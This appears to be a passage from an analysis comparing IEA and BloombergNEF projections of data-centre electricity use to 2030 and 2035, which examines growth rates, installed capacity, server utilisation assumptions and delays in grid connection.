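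Data centres would still be a modest part of world electricity demand in 2030. The IEA expects world demand to rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. In the Base Case, data centres would account for 2.8% of the 2030 total and about 9% of the growth. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reported that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings were the main sources of growth in 2025.

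### BloombergNEF's much higher figure for 2035

BloombergNEF expects data centres to use 2,354 TWh in 2035, almost twice the IEA's Base Case and 44% more than its Lift-Off Case. To reach that level from the IEA's 485 TWh in 2025, demand would have to grow about 17% a year for ten years, the same rate as in 2025.

On that path, electricity use in 2030 would be about 1,060 TWh, only 12% above the Base Case. Nearly all of the disagreement would therefore come after 2030, when the IEA projects that growth will slow to 5% a year and server shipment forecasts can no longer guide the projection. The starting points may also differ. BloombergNEF describes its forecast as a quadrupling, which implies a starting point of about 590 TWh.

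BloombergNEF's forecast of 2,354 TWh would require about 550 GW of data centres at the Base Case's ratio of capacity to electricity use. Reaching that from the IEA's 226 GW in 2030 would mean adding about 64 GW a year, nearly three times the pace the IEA expects before 2030. The memory factories of 2026 could not supply that growth, but chipmakers have nine years to build more.

BloombergNEF forecasts that data centres will use 7% of the world's electricity in 2035. Its figures imply total world use of about 33,600 TWh that year, a level the IEA expects in 2030. BloombergNEF's percentage is therefore high partly because it forecasts less electricity use outside data centres than the IEA does.

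### What companies do with their servers

The least certain input to the 2030 forecast may be how heavily data centres will use their servers. Companies rarely publish utilisation rates, so the IEA takes estimates for the United States and applies them elsewhere. If Chinese data centres leave more of their servers idle than American ones, the model will overstate their electricity use.

Each percentage point of capacity utilisation changes the total for 2030 by about 20 TWh. A range of 43% to 53% would give roughly 850 to 1,040 TWh, which is wider than the spread between the IEA's highest and lowest cases. Capacity utilisation is 48% in all four cases, so the differences between them do not reflect uncertainty about it.

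The IEA's assumption that hyperscale sites will use 51% of their installed capacity in 2030 is worth testing. Its figure for 2025 is 52%, while the Electric Power Research Institute found that 75% of grid-connected capacity was used. Both figures can be right, because the capacity of the installed equipment may be larger than the grid connection. But if hyperscale sites used 60% of their installed capacity in 2030, they would need another 67 TWh, slightly more than the difference between the Base Case and Lift-Off.

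Power shortages could make data centres use less electricity than projected. A server that has shipped but is waiting for a grid connection uses no electricity, although the model may count it as working. If a tenth of AI-focused capacity were waiting in 2030, data centres would use about 47 TWh less than projected, even if the shipment forecasts were correct.
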